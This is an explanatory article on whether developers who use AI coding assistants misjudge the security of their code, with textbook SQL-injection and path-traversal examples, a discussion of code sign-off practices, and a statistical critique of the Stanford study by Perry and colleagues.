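# Overconfidence of developers in the security of code written with AI assistants

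## Coding assistants, security flaws and human sign-off

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code while a person directs the work. Many developers now use one, and in many organisations a person must still approve the code before it goes into a product. The protection this approval gives depends on whether that person can tell secure code from insecure code. Several research groups have tested this by asking developers how secure their code is and then checking the code. The results conflict. In one early experiment, people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but rated their code as more secure, while other experiments found no clear loss of security.

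Here, a developer is overconfident when they believe a piece of code is secure and it is not. A developer who knowingly hands over a flawed prototype is therefore not overconfident. A group of developers is overconfident when more of them call their code secure than wrote secure code. People also misjudge code they wrote without AI tools, so overconfidence among an assistant's users does not by itself show that the assistant caused it.

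### How working code can be open to attack

Suppose an online shop lets customers search their past orders. The orders sit in a database, and the shop's program requests them in SQL, the standard language for database queries. A developer, or an assistant, might build the query by joining pieces of text, here in Python:

```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user
         + "' AND product = '" + search + "'")
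db.execute(query)
```

The variable `user` holds the name of the logged-in customer, and `search` holds whatever that customer typed into the search box. If Ana types `lamp`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ana' AND product = 'lamp'
```

It returns Ana's lamp orders, as the shop wanted. A tester who tries lamps, chairs and a product Ana never bought will get the right result each time, and can even confirm that Ana does not see Ben's orders.

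Now Ana types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quote mark after "lamp" closes the piece of text that the developer had opened, and the rest of Ana's input becomes part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ana' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the database returns every row for which either Ana bought a lamp or the letter a equals itself, which is every order of every customer. This is called an SQL injection, and the example is a variant of one in *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE publishes. According to MITRE, if the database server accepts several commands at once, an attacker can use the same flaw to append a command that deletes the data.

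The usual remedy is a prepared statement, also known as a parameterised query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?",
           (user, search))
```

The developer writes the whole command first, with question marks where the values belong, and passes the values separately. The database then never treats a value as part of the command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, explains that the database looks for a name that matches the entire attack string. No product is named `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, so Ana gets an empty list.

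Both versions return the same rows for every ordinary search, so both have functional correctness, meaning that they do what the developer asked on ordinary inputs. Only the joined version has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The two properties are not entirely separate, because the same flaw can make a legitimate search fail. If a customer searches for an O'Reilly book, the joined query fails because the apostrophe in the name is the same character as the quote mark. A tester who tried that name would notice the bug, but might respond by stripping apostrophes from the input. MITRE uses the same name to show that this change may reduce the risk of injection but makes the program record the wrong name.

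Researchers who test generated code score correctness and security separately. In *MACGen* (2026), a program counts as functionally correct if it passes all the functional tests, and as secure if the test cases designed for a particular flaw do not trigger it. For larger programs, the evaluation runs the finished application and launches attacks written by experts. A "secure" result in such tests means that the chosen attacks failed, not that every possible attack would fail. The distinction between correctness and security also matters for AI tools that check their own work, because *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) warns that checking code against its specification does not expose the code's weaknesses.

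### CWE labels

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number and a descriptive name. SQL injection is CWE-89. CWE-798, which MITRE's *New to CWE* uses as an example for beginners, covers passwords and cryptographic keys that a developer has written directly into the source code, where an administrator cannot change them. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the catalogue came out on October 28, 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses. SQL injection is an old problem that is still not rare. It ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

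Researchers use the labels to say which flaws they looked for and which they found. Some labels are nested within others, which affects how to read the researchers' counts. CWE-89, for example, falls under a broader entry for injection into data queries and has a narrower entry beneath it for injection through Hibernate, a Java library. Two people can therefore correctly give the same flaw different numbers.

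A weakness is also different from a vulnerability. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. (The CVE Program publicly lists individual vulnerabilities in real products, while CWE lists types of weakness.) For example, the joined query could be in a script that only its author runs, on search terms the author has fixed in advance. The script contains the weakness CWE-89, but an outsider has no way to feed it an attack string. Researchers who scan source code for CWE patterns would count this script as flawed, but researchers who attack running programs probably would not.

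### Completion, chat and agents

Developers have used these assistants in three main ways, which differ in how much code a person judges at a time.

Inline completion was the first form of AI coding assistance. GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, opened a technical preview of its assistant Copilot in June 2021. As a developer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, which the developer can accept with a keystroke, edit or ignore. The developer makes many small decisions, each about code shown next to their own.

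Chat assistants spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes a problem in ordinary words, receives a block of code, usually with an explanation, and copies some or all of it into the program. The blocks are larger than those from code completion, but the developer still has to fit them together and so handles most of the code at least once.

Coding agents, which plan a change, edit files, run the code and repeat these steps with little human input, became ordinary products in 2025. GitHub's August announcement, *Copilot coding agent* (2025), describes how a developer delegates a task and Copilot works on it in the background. Copilot then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that people can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code, and requests a review. By October, a developer could also ask Copilot to change a pull request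 that a person had already opened (GitHub, 2025). Copilot puts its changes in a new pull request on top of the old one, which stays as it was until the developer merges them. A developer who works this way may see no code until the whole change is finished, which makes the job closer to reviewing than to writing.

The research has lagged behind the products. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools, two from 2023, 14 from 2024 and 19 from 2025. The surveys mostly covered ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, only four covered quality assurance, and the IBM team found a notable lack of work on agents. Most of the security experiments also used older models, from 2022 to 2024. Their participants mostly judged completions and chat answers, whereas a developer in late 2026 may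 well approve a change that an agent wrote from start to finish.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about AI and insecure code often slide between three claims.

One problem is that the model writes insecure code. Researchers can test this without any developers by giving the model a set of tasks and examining the code it produces. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), for example, turns each of 150 real vulnerability scenarios into tasks at the scale of a function, a file and a whole repository, then tests separately whether the resulting code works and whether it is secure.

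Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a post by a security researcher who has run an experiment on the question, distinguishes the claim that models suggest insecure code from the claim that people who use an assistant ship less secure code. People edit, reject and rewrite suggestions, so many of the flaws a model proposes never reach the finished program. Grading the model's output therefore cannot show whether the finished code is less secure. Sandoval argues that testing this requires real people writing real code, a task on which security mistakes matter, and a control group. The control group is needed because developers were joining strings into SQL queries long before language models existed. If the people in a study would have done so anyway, an assistant that suggests it has not made their code any worse.

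Another claim is that people who use an assistant think their code is safer than it is. To test this, researchers have to ask developers how secure they think their code is and compare the answers with an independent check of the same code. To show that the assistant causes the misjudgement, they also need the same judgements from a control group working without one.

The joined query shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose an assistant proposes it to four developers. The first recognises the danger and writes a prepared statement instead, so the model's insecure code is never shipped. The second keeps the query but would have written the same thing unaided. The third keeps it for a one-afternoon demonstration on invented data, knowing that it is unsafe. Only the fourth, who puts the query in the live shop and believes that it is secure, is overconfident.

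Overconfidence can grow even as code improves. In an invented example, developers without an assistant write secure programs 40% of the time and call their programs secure 50% of the time. With an assistant, they write secure programs 60% of the time and call them secure 90% of the time. Their code is more secure, but the gap between their judgment and the truth has grown from 10 to 30 percentage points. Evidence that newer models write safer code would therefore not, on its own, show that the people approving it have become better at judging its security.

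### What sign-off means

Sign-off is a named person's approval of code before a team merges or releases it. That person may be the author, a colleague or a manager, and a single change can need approval from all three.

The minimum form of sign-off is the author's own judgement that the code is finished. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, make this a formal step by requiring whoever submits a change to add a line reading "Signed-off-by" and their name. Under the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the line certifies that the submitter wrote the change or otherwise has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence, not that the code is secure. The documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* sets stricter rules for AI-assisted work. Only a human may add the line, and that human must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility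 for the contribution.

A colleague then reviews the code. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a pull request, approve it or request changes, and project administrators can require approvals before anyone merges. Kernel developers record a review with a "Reviewed-by" line, which declares that the reviewer has carried out a technical review and believes the change is free of known issues that would count against including it. The kernel documentation calls this a statement of opinion, and the reviewer does not guarantee that the change will work properly. A reviewer who has never heard of SQL injection could therefore add the line to the joined query in good faith.

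Agents blur the line between author and reviewer, because a developer can give Copilot a task and then approve the result. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* in effect treats that developer as an author. Where a project requires approvals and Copilot asks the developer for a review, their approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve the change too. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) describes a feature that lets Copilot's own review count towards that number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. A team that requires only one approval and switches the feature on can merge a change that no second person has read. Copilot's approval is not sign-off in the sense used here, because no named person has given it.

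Release approval is the most formal kind of sign-off. Companies that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Under its requirement 6.2.3.1, reproduced on the website WithPCI, someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change, and management must review and approve it before release. The stated objective is a review process that discovers vulnerabilities effectively, but the rule specifies who must review the code and not how much they must find. Stanford University has a similar policy, under which management approves the *results* of the code review. NIST, the US standards agency, gives comparable examples in its draft guidance on secure development, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025). In one, the owner of a body of code approves every change that others make to it. In another, a senior leader or leadership team is accountable for releasing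 the software, though a leader at that level will seldom read the code.

All of these arrangements determine who is responsible for the software, however carefully that person checked it. They keep vulnerabilities out only if someone involved recognises them. Suppose the joined query's author tries a few searches, gets the right orders back and judges the code secure. The reviewer finds the query readable, sees that all the tests pass, knows of no problem and approves it. The manager who authorises the release relies on the record of that review and has no separate evidence about the query.

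## How researchers measure whether developers misjudge their code

The developer who wrote the joined query misjudged one piece of code. To measure how often this happens, researchers assign people to work with or without an assistant, score the security of their code, ask them how secure they think it is, and compare their answers with the scores. Choices at each step can change the result.

### Assigning people to work with or without the assistant

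Randomly assigning developers to work with or without an assistant makes the two groups alike on average. If developers chose for themselves, the less experienced might choose the assistant more often, and any difference in the code could come from their inexperience. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned two people to the assistant for every one without it, partly because they also wanted to watch how people used it. The final groups had 33 people with the assistant and 14 without.

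Alternatively, each participant can work both with and without the assistant. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) gave every participant two problems, one to solve with Copilot and one without, and varied both the order and which problem came with Copilot. A very skilled programmer then contributes one result to each side of the comparison. The drawback is that one problem may be harder than the other, since the two have to differ to keep participants from reusing what they learned the first time. In this study, one problem took 27 minutes on average and the other 43.

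People in the control group may also use AI when they should not. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' screens and dropped five of 49 for breaking the rules. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers working remotely and had to rely on the freelancers' own reports. The researchers also hid the purpose of the study, because a pilot participant had quit on learning that the task had to be done without AI.

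Some researchers instead compare code that people wrote alone with code that a model wrote alone. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that such a comparison has to be "species-fair". People and models should get the same exercise and instructions, and their code should run in the same environment. Researchers should match the model to people of comparable skill, and should score security only for code that works. Several earlier comparisons do not meet this standard. In one, the models received a description and function signature extracted from finished human code, so they arguably started from a different task. In another, one person wrote all the human code. Even a fair comparison would not show what code a person working with an assistant would submit, or what they would believe about its security.

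### Scoring the code

Most of these teams had people read the code. Usually two raters label each solution independently and then discuss the cases on which they differ. To show that the labels do not depend on who was reading, they report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

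A kappa of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 solutions insecure, and they give the same label to 90 of them. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 68: 64 that both call insecure and 4 that both call secure. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, so the agreement is much weaker than 90% suggests.

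For security, Perry and colleagues report kappas between 0.68 and 0.88, depending on the task, while Asare and colleagues report 0.96 and Mousavi and colleagues 0.97. The latter two are probably higher partly because those teams asked whether each flaw on a fixed list was present, which leaves less room for judgement than an overall grade. Kappa measures only consistency, so two raters who overlook the same flaw still count as agreeing. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) report no kappa in *Lost at C* because three of them read the code together. They worked from copies that did not show which group the code's author belonged to, which guards against raters finding what they expect. The reading took 66 person-hours.

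Static analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it, would save researchers much work, but several teams tried one and gave up. Asare and colleagues found that CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, missed every flaw in their test samples. It did find the flaws in its own published examples, so a faulty setup did not explain the misses. Sandoval and colleagues found that CodeQL missed too many real flaws and reported too many false ones. Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a specialised scanner, without success on one of their tasks and knew of no tool for the other.

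Fuzzing runs programs on random inputs to make them crash. Sandoval and colleagues expected it to undercount flaws because a crash stops the program before it reaches any later ones. Jost and colleagues used two scanners, but only to check the work of two human reviewers. Egli and Balebako chose static analysis because it gives the same answer every time and needs no human labour, but in their trial it flagged too few problems to support a conclusion about security.

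If researchers miss a flaw when scoring the code, they count a developer who wrongly believed the code was secure as correct, and so miss that developer's overconfidence.

The teams also differ in how they turn flaws into a score. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one flaw makes a solution insecure. This is close to how an attacker sees it, but it can hide real differences. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, at least 93% of the working solutions in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending an unintended request. All-or-nothing scoring would have failed nearly everyone and hidden the fact that 40% of those without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two groups that used Google's Gemini.

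Graded scoring records differences in how secure solutions are. Jost and colleagues gave up to five points, and Asare and colleagues used the percentage of possible flaws that a solution avoided. Perry and colleagues used a "partially secure" category, defined separately for each task, in four of the five tasks they analysed. But a points system usually counts all flaws equally, so a solution that scores four out of five may still let an attacker read the whole database.

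A plain count of flaws penalises participants who finish more of the work. Sandoval and colleagues therefore divided the number of flaws in each student's scored functions by the lines of code in those functions, and did the same for severe flaws alone. But padding the code improves this score, because one flaw in 20 lines counts half as much as one flaw in 10. The students with an AI assistant wrote 281 lines on average, against 248 for the control group. In functions that compiled, the assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line than the control group but slightly more per function, 2.21 against 2.09. Both differences are small, but which group looks better depends on whether flaws are counted per line or per function.

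### Asking authors what they believe

Researchers usually measure how secure developers believe their code is by asking how far they agree with a statement. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked participants to rate "I believe that I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To detect misjudgment, the question has to be about the same code that the researchers score. Jost and colleagues asked how far people trusted Gemini and how capable they felt of developing secure software, but someone who distrusts the tool in general can still misjudge a particular piece of code. Kudriavtseva et al. (2025) asked 105 developers how they perceived the security of AI-generated code, but without scored code to compare with the answers, it is impossible to tell how many were mistaken.

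The way researchers treat the middle option, "neutral", can change the result. A person who ticks it may have no idea whether the code is secure, may think it is partly secure, or may never have considered the matter. One task in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues was to open an encrypted connection in Java, and none of the 44 solutions was fully secure. The researchers counted only participants who disagreed that their code was secure as having recognised this. One of the 22 people with Copilot did so, and three of the 22 without, which suggests that the Copilot users were slightly less aware of the problem. But seven Copilot users had answered "neutral", against two in the other group. Only 14 Copilot users agreed that their code was secure, against 17 in the other group, so by that measure they were slightly less overconfident. Both differences are too small to support a conclusion,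 but the example shows why researchers should publish the counts for all five answers.

Averages can also hide how many developers call their code secure. A group in which everyone answers 3 has the same mean as one in which half answer 1 and half answer 5, even though nobody in the first group called their code secure and half of the second did so emphatically.

### Comparing belief with security

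The simplest comparison is the belief gap:

belief gap = share of solutions rated secure − share that are secure

A positive gap means the group is overconfident. If developers are assigned at random to work with or without the assistant, the gap with it minus the gap without it estimates how much the assistant adds to the gap.

Two other measures follow individual solutions. The false assurance rate is the share of insecure solutions whose authors rate them secure:

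false assurance rate = insecure solutions rated secure / all insecure solutions

The other has the same numerator but divides by the solutions that their authors rated secure:

share of rated-secure code that is insecure = insecure solutions rated secure / all solutions rated secure

The false assurance rate measures how often developers who write insecure code fail to notice that it is insecure. The share of code rated secure that is actually insecure matters more to a manager who has only the developer's rating and wants to know how far to trust it.

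In an invented example, 40 of 100 people working without AI write secure code, and 50 say theirs is secure. Of 100 people working with AI, 30 write secure code, and 60 say theirs is secure. The belief gaps are 10 and 30 percentage points, so the assistant adds 20 points. These totals don't show which people were right. The table gives two possibilities.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief gap | 10 points | 30 points |
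| **If all secure solutions are among those rated secure** | | |
| False assurance rate | 10 of 60 (17%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Rated-secure code that is insecure | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| **If ratings are unrelated to security** | | |
| False assurance rate | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Rated-secure code that is insecure | 30 of 50 (60%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The belief gap does not show how well developers can tell which solutions are secure. In the group with AI, 60 of the 100 solutions were rated secure and 30 were secure, so the gap is 30 points however the ratings and the secure solutions overlap. If all 30 secure solutions are among the 60 rated secure, half of those 60 are insecure. That is a bad result, but the ratings are still useful, because the other 40 solutions are all insecure and a team that set them aside would raise its share of secure code from 30% to 50%.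 If the ratings are unrelated to security, 70% of the code rated secure is insecure, the same as in the whole group, and the ratings do not help the team choose. Even a gap of zero does not guarantee good judgement, since 50 people could write secure code while a different 50 believed that they had.

The belief gap also depends on how strictly researchers define secure code. In one task, Perry and colleagues asked participants to write code that signs a message with a cryptographic key. Only 3% of those with an AI assistant wrote a fully secure solution, compared with 21% of those without one. If partially secure solutions also count, the figures are 64% and 86%. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the assisted group had called their code secure. Their belief gap would be 67 percentage points under the strict definition and 6 under the lenient one.

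### When the assistant changes who is compared

Random assignment makes the groups with and without an assistant alike overall, but the assistant can affect who writes insecure code. Comparing the two groups' confidence only among people who wrote insecure code is therefore unfair.

In a hypothetical comparison, each group of 100 developers contains 40 experts, who always write secure code and know it, and 30 beginners, who never do and know that too. The other 30 are competent and write secure code alone, but with an assistant they accept an insecure suggestion. They believe their code is secure in both cases. Without the assistant, only the beginners write insecure code, so the false assurance rate is zero. With it, the rate rises to 50%, because half of the 60 people who write insecure code believe it is secure. The belief gap rises from zero to 30 points. The assistant has made the code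 worse without making anyone more confident, since 70 people in each group call their code secure. The danger is real, but advice to "trust the assistant less" would wrongly assume that the gap came from increased confidence.

Perry and colleagues compared how people with insecure solutions to an encryption task rated the security of their own work. The average rating was 3.5 among those who had an AI assistant and 2.0 among those who did not. The paper puts 17 of the 33 people with the assistant in the "insecure" category, but only two of the 14 without it. If the averages cover that category alone, the 2.0 comes from two people. The paper also reports that, on every task, the assisted group as a whole rated its answers as more secure than the unassisted group did. This is better evidence because it compares the whole groups to which people were randomly assigned.

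Scoring only working code can cause the same problem. On the harder task in Mousavi and colleagues' study, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, against 10 of 22 without. If Copilot mostly helped weaker programmers produce working code, their security mistakes would count against the Copilot group, while similar people in the control group would be excluded. Mousavi and colleagues reduced the problem by also scoring code that needed only minor fixes. Researchers can also keep failed solutions in the total as a separate outcome, as Perry and colleagues did.

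Excluding failed code can also skew comparisons between models. Egli and Balebako planned 3,900 samples, with five OpenAI models attempting 13 exercises 60 times each. They ran 3,832, of which 2,615 gave the correct output, and some models never solved some exercises. Comparing only the correct code would therefore compare one model's answers to easy exercises with another's answers to harder ones. The human code was selected even more strictly. Much of it came from high-ranking entries in a public series of programming puzzles, and all of it ran without functional errors, so it could not represent developers in general. Egli and Balebako acknowledge this and present the trial as a test of their method.

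### When "no effect" means too few people

A test that finds no significant difference may have had little chance of finding one. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. In the invented example, where the assistant lowers the share of secure code from 40% to 30%, an experiment with 100 people in each group would miss the drop about two times in three. It would need roughly 350 people in each group to reach 80% power, far more than any of the experiments described here had.

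Small samples are normal in this field because developers are expensive and hard to recruit. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, examined 54 papers on developers and security and found that only 9.3% included a power analysis. In the 20 studies that reported enough detail, average power was 74% for large effects, 46% for medium ones and 13% for small ones. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) reports that security user studies in general had a median power of 68% for medium effects and 12% for small ones, before correction for multiple tests.

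Jost and colleagues calculated in advance that 159 people would give them 80% power to detect a medium effect, but they could score only the 138 whose code worked. After adjusting for experience and other factors, they estimated the chance of passing a security check at 36% without AI and 46% with the paid version of Gemini. The p-value was 0.065, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they reported no significant difference. This result does not prove that the paid tool makes no difference, because it is compatible with a sizeable benefit as well as with no effect.

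Researchers who want to show that an assistant does little harm need a different test, such as the non-inferiority test that Sandoval and colleagues used. Medical researchers often use it to check that a new treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse. Here, the starting assumption was that the assistant raises the rate of flaws per line by more than 10%, and the test checked whether the data were strong enough to reject this. If the control group had 10 severe flaws in every 100 lines, the limit for the assisted group would be 11. For severe flaws, the data were strong enough in functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly fell short in functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). The 10% limit is a value judgement, which Sandoval and colleagues took from medical practice because software security has no agreed figure. A bank might reasonably want a stricter limit, and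 Sandoval and colleagues published their data so that others could run the test with a different one.

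## The Stanford experiment: less secure code, rated more secure

Much of the worry about overconfident developers goes back to a single experiment by Perry and colleagues, four researchers at Stanford University. They posted the first version of their paper on November 7, 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it at a computer security conference a year later. They concluded that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Both conclusions rest on the same 47 people, and the evidence is suggestive for the first and considerably weaker for the second.

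### Forty-seven people and a Codex model

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people through e-mail and word of mouth, gave each a $30 gift card, and kept the 47 who passed a screening question and stayed to the end. The question was what a short loop does (it reverses a piece of text), so it screened out few people other than those who could not program. Two thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, another 19% were graduate students, and 87% were between 18 and 24. Only seven were not students. Random assignment gave six of those seven the assistant, so the experiment cannot compare professionals with and without it. The groups were better matched on training, since 10 of the 33 people with the assistant and four of the 14 without it had taken a security class.

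The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's Codex family, which was trained on public code. It was a text-completion model rather than a chatbot, so a participant could type a comment, an instruction or the first line of a function and get back a likely continuation. The team built its own desktop program instead of using a commercial product such as Copilot. Participants wrote prompts in one panel and copied the output into an editor, and they could change how long and how varied the output was. Both groups could search the web, so the experiment compared people who had a search engine with people who had both a search engine and Codex.

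Participants had up to two hours for six tasks, and the instructions described the problems as security-related. Five tasks counted:

- encrypt and decrypt a piece of text with a given key (Python)
- sign a message with a given key (Python)
- open a file, but only if it is inside the directory `/safedir` (Python)
- add a student's name and age to a database table (JavaScript and SQL)
- turn a whole number into text with commas, so that 7000000 becomes "7,000,000" (C)

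The sixth task was to display a user's input in a browser window. The team dropped it afterwards because the wording was so vague that many participants just used an alert box. Only the `/safedir` task stated a security requirement. In the others, participants had to work out for themselves what could go wrong.

### Secure answers by task

Perry and colleagues' lecture slides on the experiment give the share of fully secure answers in each group. The first version of the paper also shows how many of those answers met all the task's requirements. The table gives the percentages as numbers of people.

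| Task | Secure, with assistant (of 33) | Secure, without (of 14) | Secure and fully correct, with | Secure and fully correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 7 | 6 |
| Signing | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted directory | 3 (9%) | 4 (29%) | 3 | 4 |
| SQL | 13 (39%) | 9 (64%) | 11 | 9 |
| Number with commas (C) | 7 (21%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 1 |

Some figures differ by about one participant between versions of the paper, but in every version the group without the assistant did better on four tasks and tied on the fifth.

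The tie on the C task means little, because only one of the ten answers that counted as secure was also fully correct. The others left out the commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or did not work, and a program that does less has fewer places for a flaw. Codex was also bad at C and often produced JavaScript or Go instead. Across the tasks, 22 of the assisted group's 165 answers (13%) were both secure and fully correct, compared with 23 of the control group's 70 (33%).

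People without the assistant did not do well either. About two thirds of their answers were not fully secure, even though they could consult the web.

The SQL task is the same problem as the shop's order search. Codex sometimes produced a prepared statement but more often built the query by joining pieces of text. Of the 33 people with the assistant, 12 submitted code open to injection, compared with one of the 14 without it. On the encryption task, the worst answers used ciphers that anyone with a little training can break. The lecture slides show that Codex, given the task's own wording, wrote a function that combines each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key when it runs out. Running the function twice returns the original message, so it passes the obvious test of encrypting a message and then decrypting it.

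### A path check that never resolves the path

On the directory task, Participant 1004 first asked Codex for a function that opens a file and then added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir`. Codex produced a function that refuses any path not beginning with "/safedir", and the participant submitted it. In outline, such a function looks like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
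        return None
    return open(path)
```

It opens `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the user accounts on many systems. A developer who tries one file inside the directory and one outside will see both tests pass.

An attacker can request `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The check allows it because the text begins with "/safedir". But two dots in a path mean "go up one level", so the operating system goes from `/safedir` up to the top of the file system, then down into `etc`, and opens `passwd`.

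A symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to another place on the disk, also gets past the check. The team tested answers with the path `/safedir/b/a.txt`, where `b` was a link to a directory outside `/safedir`. That path has no suspicious dots, so a developer who had only learned to look for those would miss the link.

The remedy is to find out where the path really leads before checking it:

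```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real.startswith("/safedir/"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

The function `realpath` resolves any `..` and symbolic links in the path and returns the final location. The slash added after "safedir" is also needed, because without it a neighbouring directory called `/safedir-old` would pass the check.

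Perry and colleagues scored an answer as partially secure if it blocked either ".." sequences or symbolic links, and as secure only if it blocked both. MITRE's *CWE-22* catalogues the flaw as path traversal, and CVEFeed's copy of the entry includes an almost identical faulty check in Java. Participant 1004 had thought about security and asked for it, but did not know that a path can start with the name of one directory and lead outside it.

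### Where the flaws came from

Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and traced each mistake in the assisted group to its source. In the first version of the paper, Perry and colleagues report that 73% of the assisted group mishandled symbolic links because of the assistant and another 15% for other reasons. The figures were 30% and 6% for SQL injection, and 48% and 15% for unsafe random numbers in the signing task. For every type of flaw that occurred, the assistant caused at least as many mistakes as all other sources combined.

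That is good evidence about how the flaws got into the code, but some of these people might have made the same mistakes alone. On the directory task, 10 of the 14 people without the assistant did not write a fully secure answer either.

The two groups looked things up differently, which may explain part of the gap. According to the lecture slides by Perry and colleagues, people in the control group visited the documentation of the software libraries they used, while people with the assistant relied on it instead. On the signing task, Codex tended to choose a library whose documentation warns that it is not secure. Someone who received finished code could miss that warning because they had no need to open the library's web page.

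For example, Codex gave Participant 1008 signing code that lacked an import statement. The participant used the error messages to work out which library to import, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed. Despite this careful work on functional correctness, the code was insecure.

Participant 1010 received encryption code that used AES, a sound modern cipher, in a mode that also produces an authentication tag. The tag is a short code that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. The function encrypted the message correctly but did not return the tag, and the participant took this to mean that the tag was not needed.

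The warnings in the paper's discussion are mainly about inexperienced developers. But according to the participant tables, participant 1008 had been programming for 44 years and participant 1010 for 48, longer than anyone else in the experiment. Participant 1010 had also taken a security class. Two people are too few to prove anything about experience in general, but they are a reason not to assume that it protects people on an unfamiliar task.

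One flaw in the C task arose when people joined generated code to the rest of their program. Some asked Codex for a small function to handle negative numbers, and the function flipped the sign by multiplying by −1. The usual whole-number type in C runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. Flipping its sign typically gives the same negative number back, and the rest of the program then works on a value it wasn't written to handle. Only people with the assistant made this kind of mistake.

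### How strong the evidence of less secure code is

The control group had 14 people, so one person changes its result by seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues used the word "significantly" in the paper's abstract but left it out of their abstract for a 2023 workshop, which has only "less secure code". The workshop wording fits the numbers better.

In their broadest test, Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and used logistic regression to estimate how having the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, adjusting for other differences between people, such as whether they had taken a security class. The effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance. If the assistant made no difference, a result at least this extreme would turn up in about one experiment in 18.

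They also tested each task separately. Running five tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the final version corrects for this, and after the correction the assistant has no significant effect on any single task. The uncorrected p-values in the first version were 0.046 for encryption, 0.070 for SQL, 0.159 for signing, 0.386 for the directory and 0.848 for C. The final version cites the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that compares the five p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. A result counts as significant if its p-value, or any larger one, is at or below its own limit, and none of these five is.

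Another reason to doubt the signing figure is that, in the same regression, the estimated effect of being a student has a standard error of 3,487, while most other estimates have standard errors of about one. Such a large standard error typically occurs when one category contains no successes, and only four people in the experiment wrote a fully secure signing function.

Several tests of particular flaws have p-values below 0.05 without correction for multiple testing. Perry and colleagues report p < 0.05 for SQL injection and p < 0.02 for integer overflow in the C task. They distinguished 12 types of mistake across the five tasks, and 12 tests would produce an average of 0.6 such results by chance. Several is therefore a little more than chance would predict, but this is not strong support for any single result.

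The results also depend on the choice of statistical test. In the first version, the differences in fully secure answers on the signing and directory tasks had p-values below 0.05. Both rose to about 0.1 after the team switched to a test that suits groups of unequal size and spread. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts and suits small samples, gives a p-value of roughly 0.07 for the SQL comparison of 12 insecure answers out of 33 with one out of 14. The evidence is stronger for encryption, where the same test gives about 0.02 for 17 insecure answers out of 33 against two out of 14, again before any correction.

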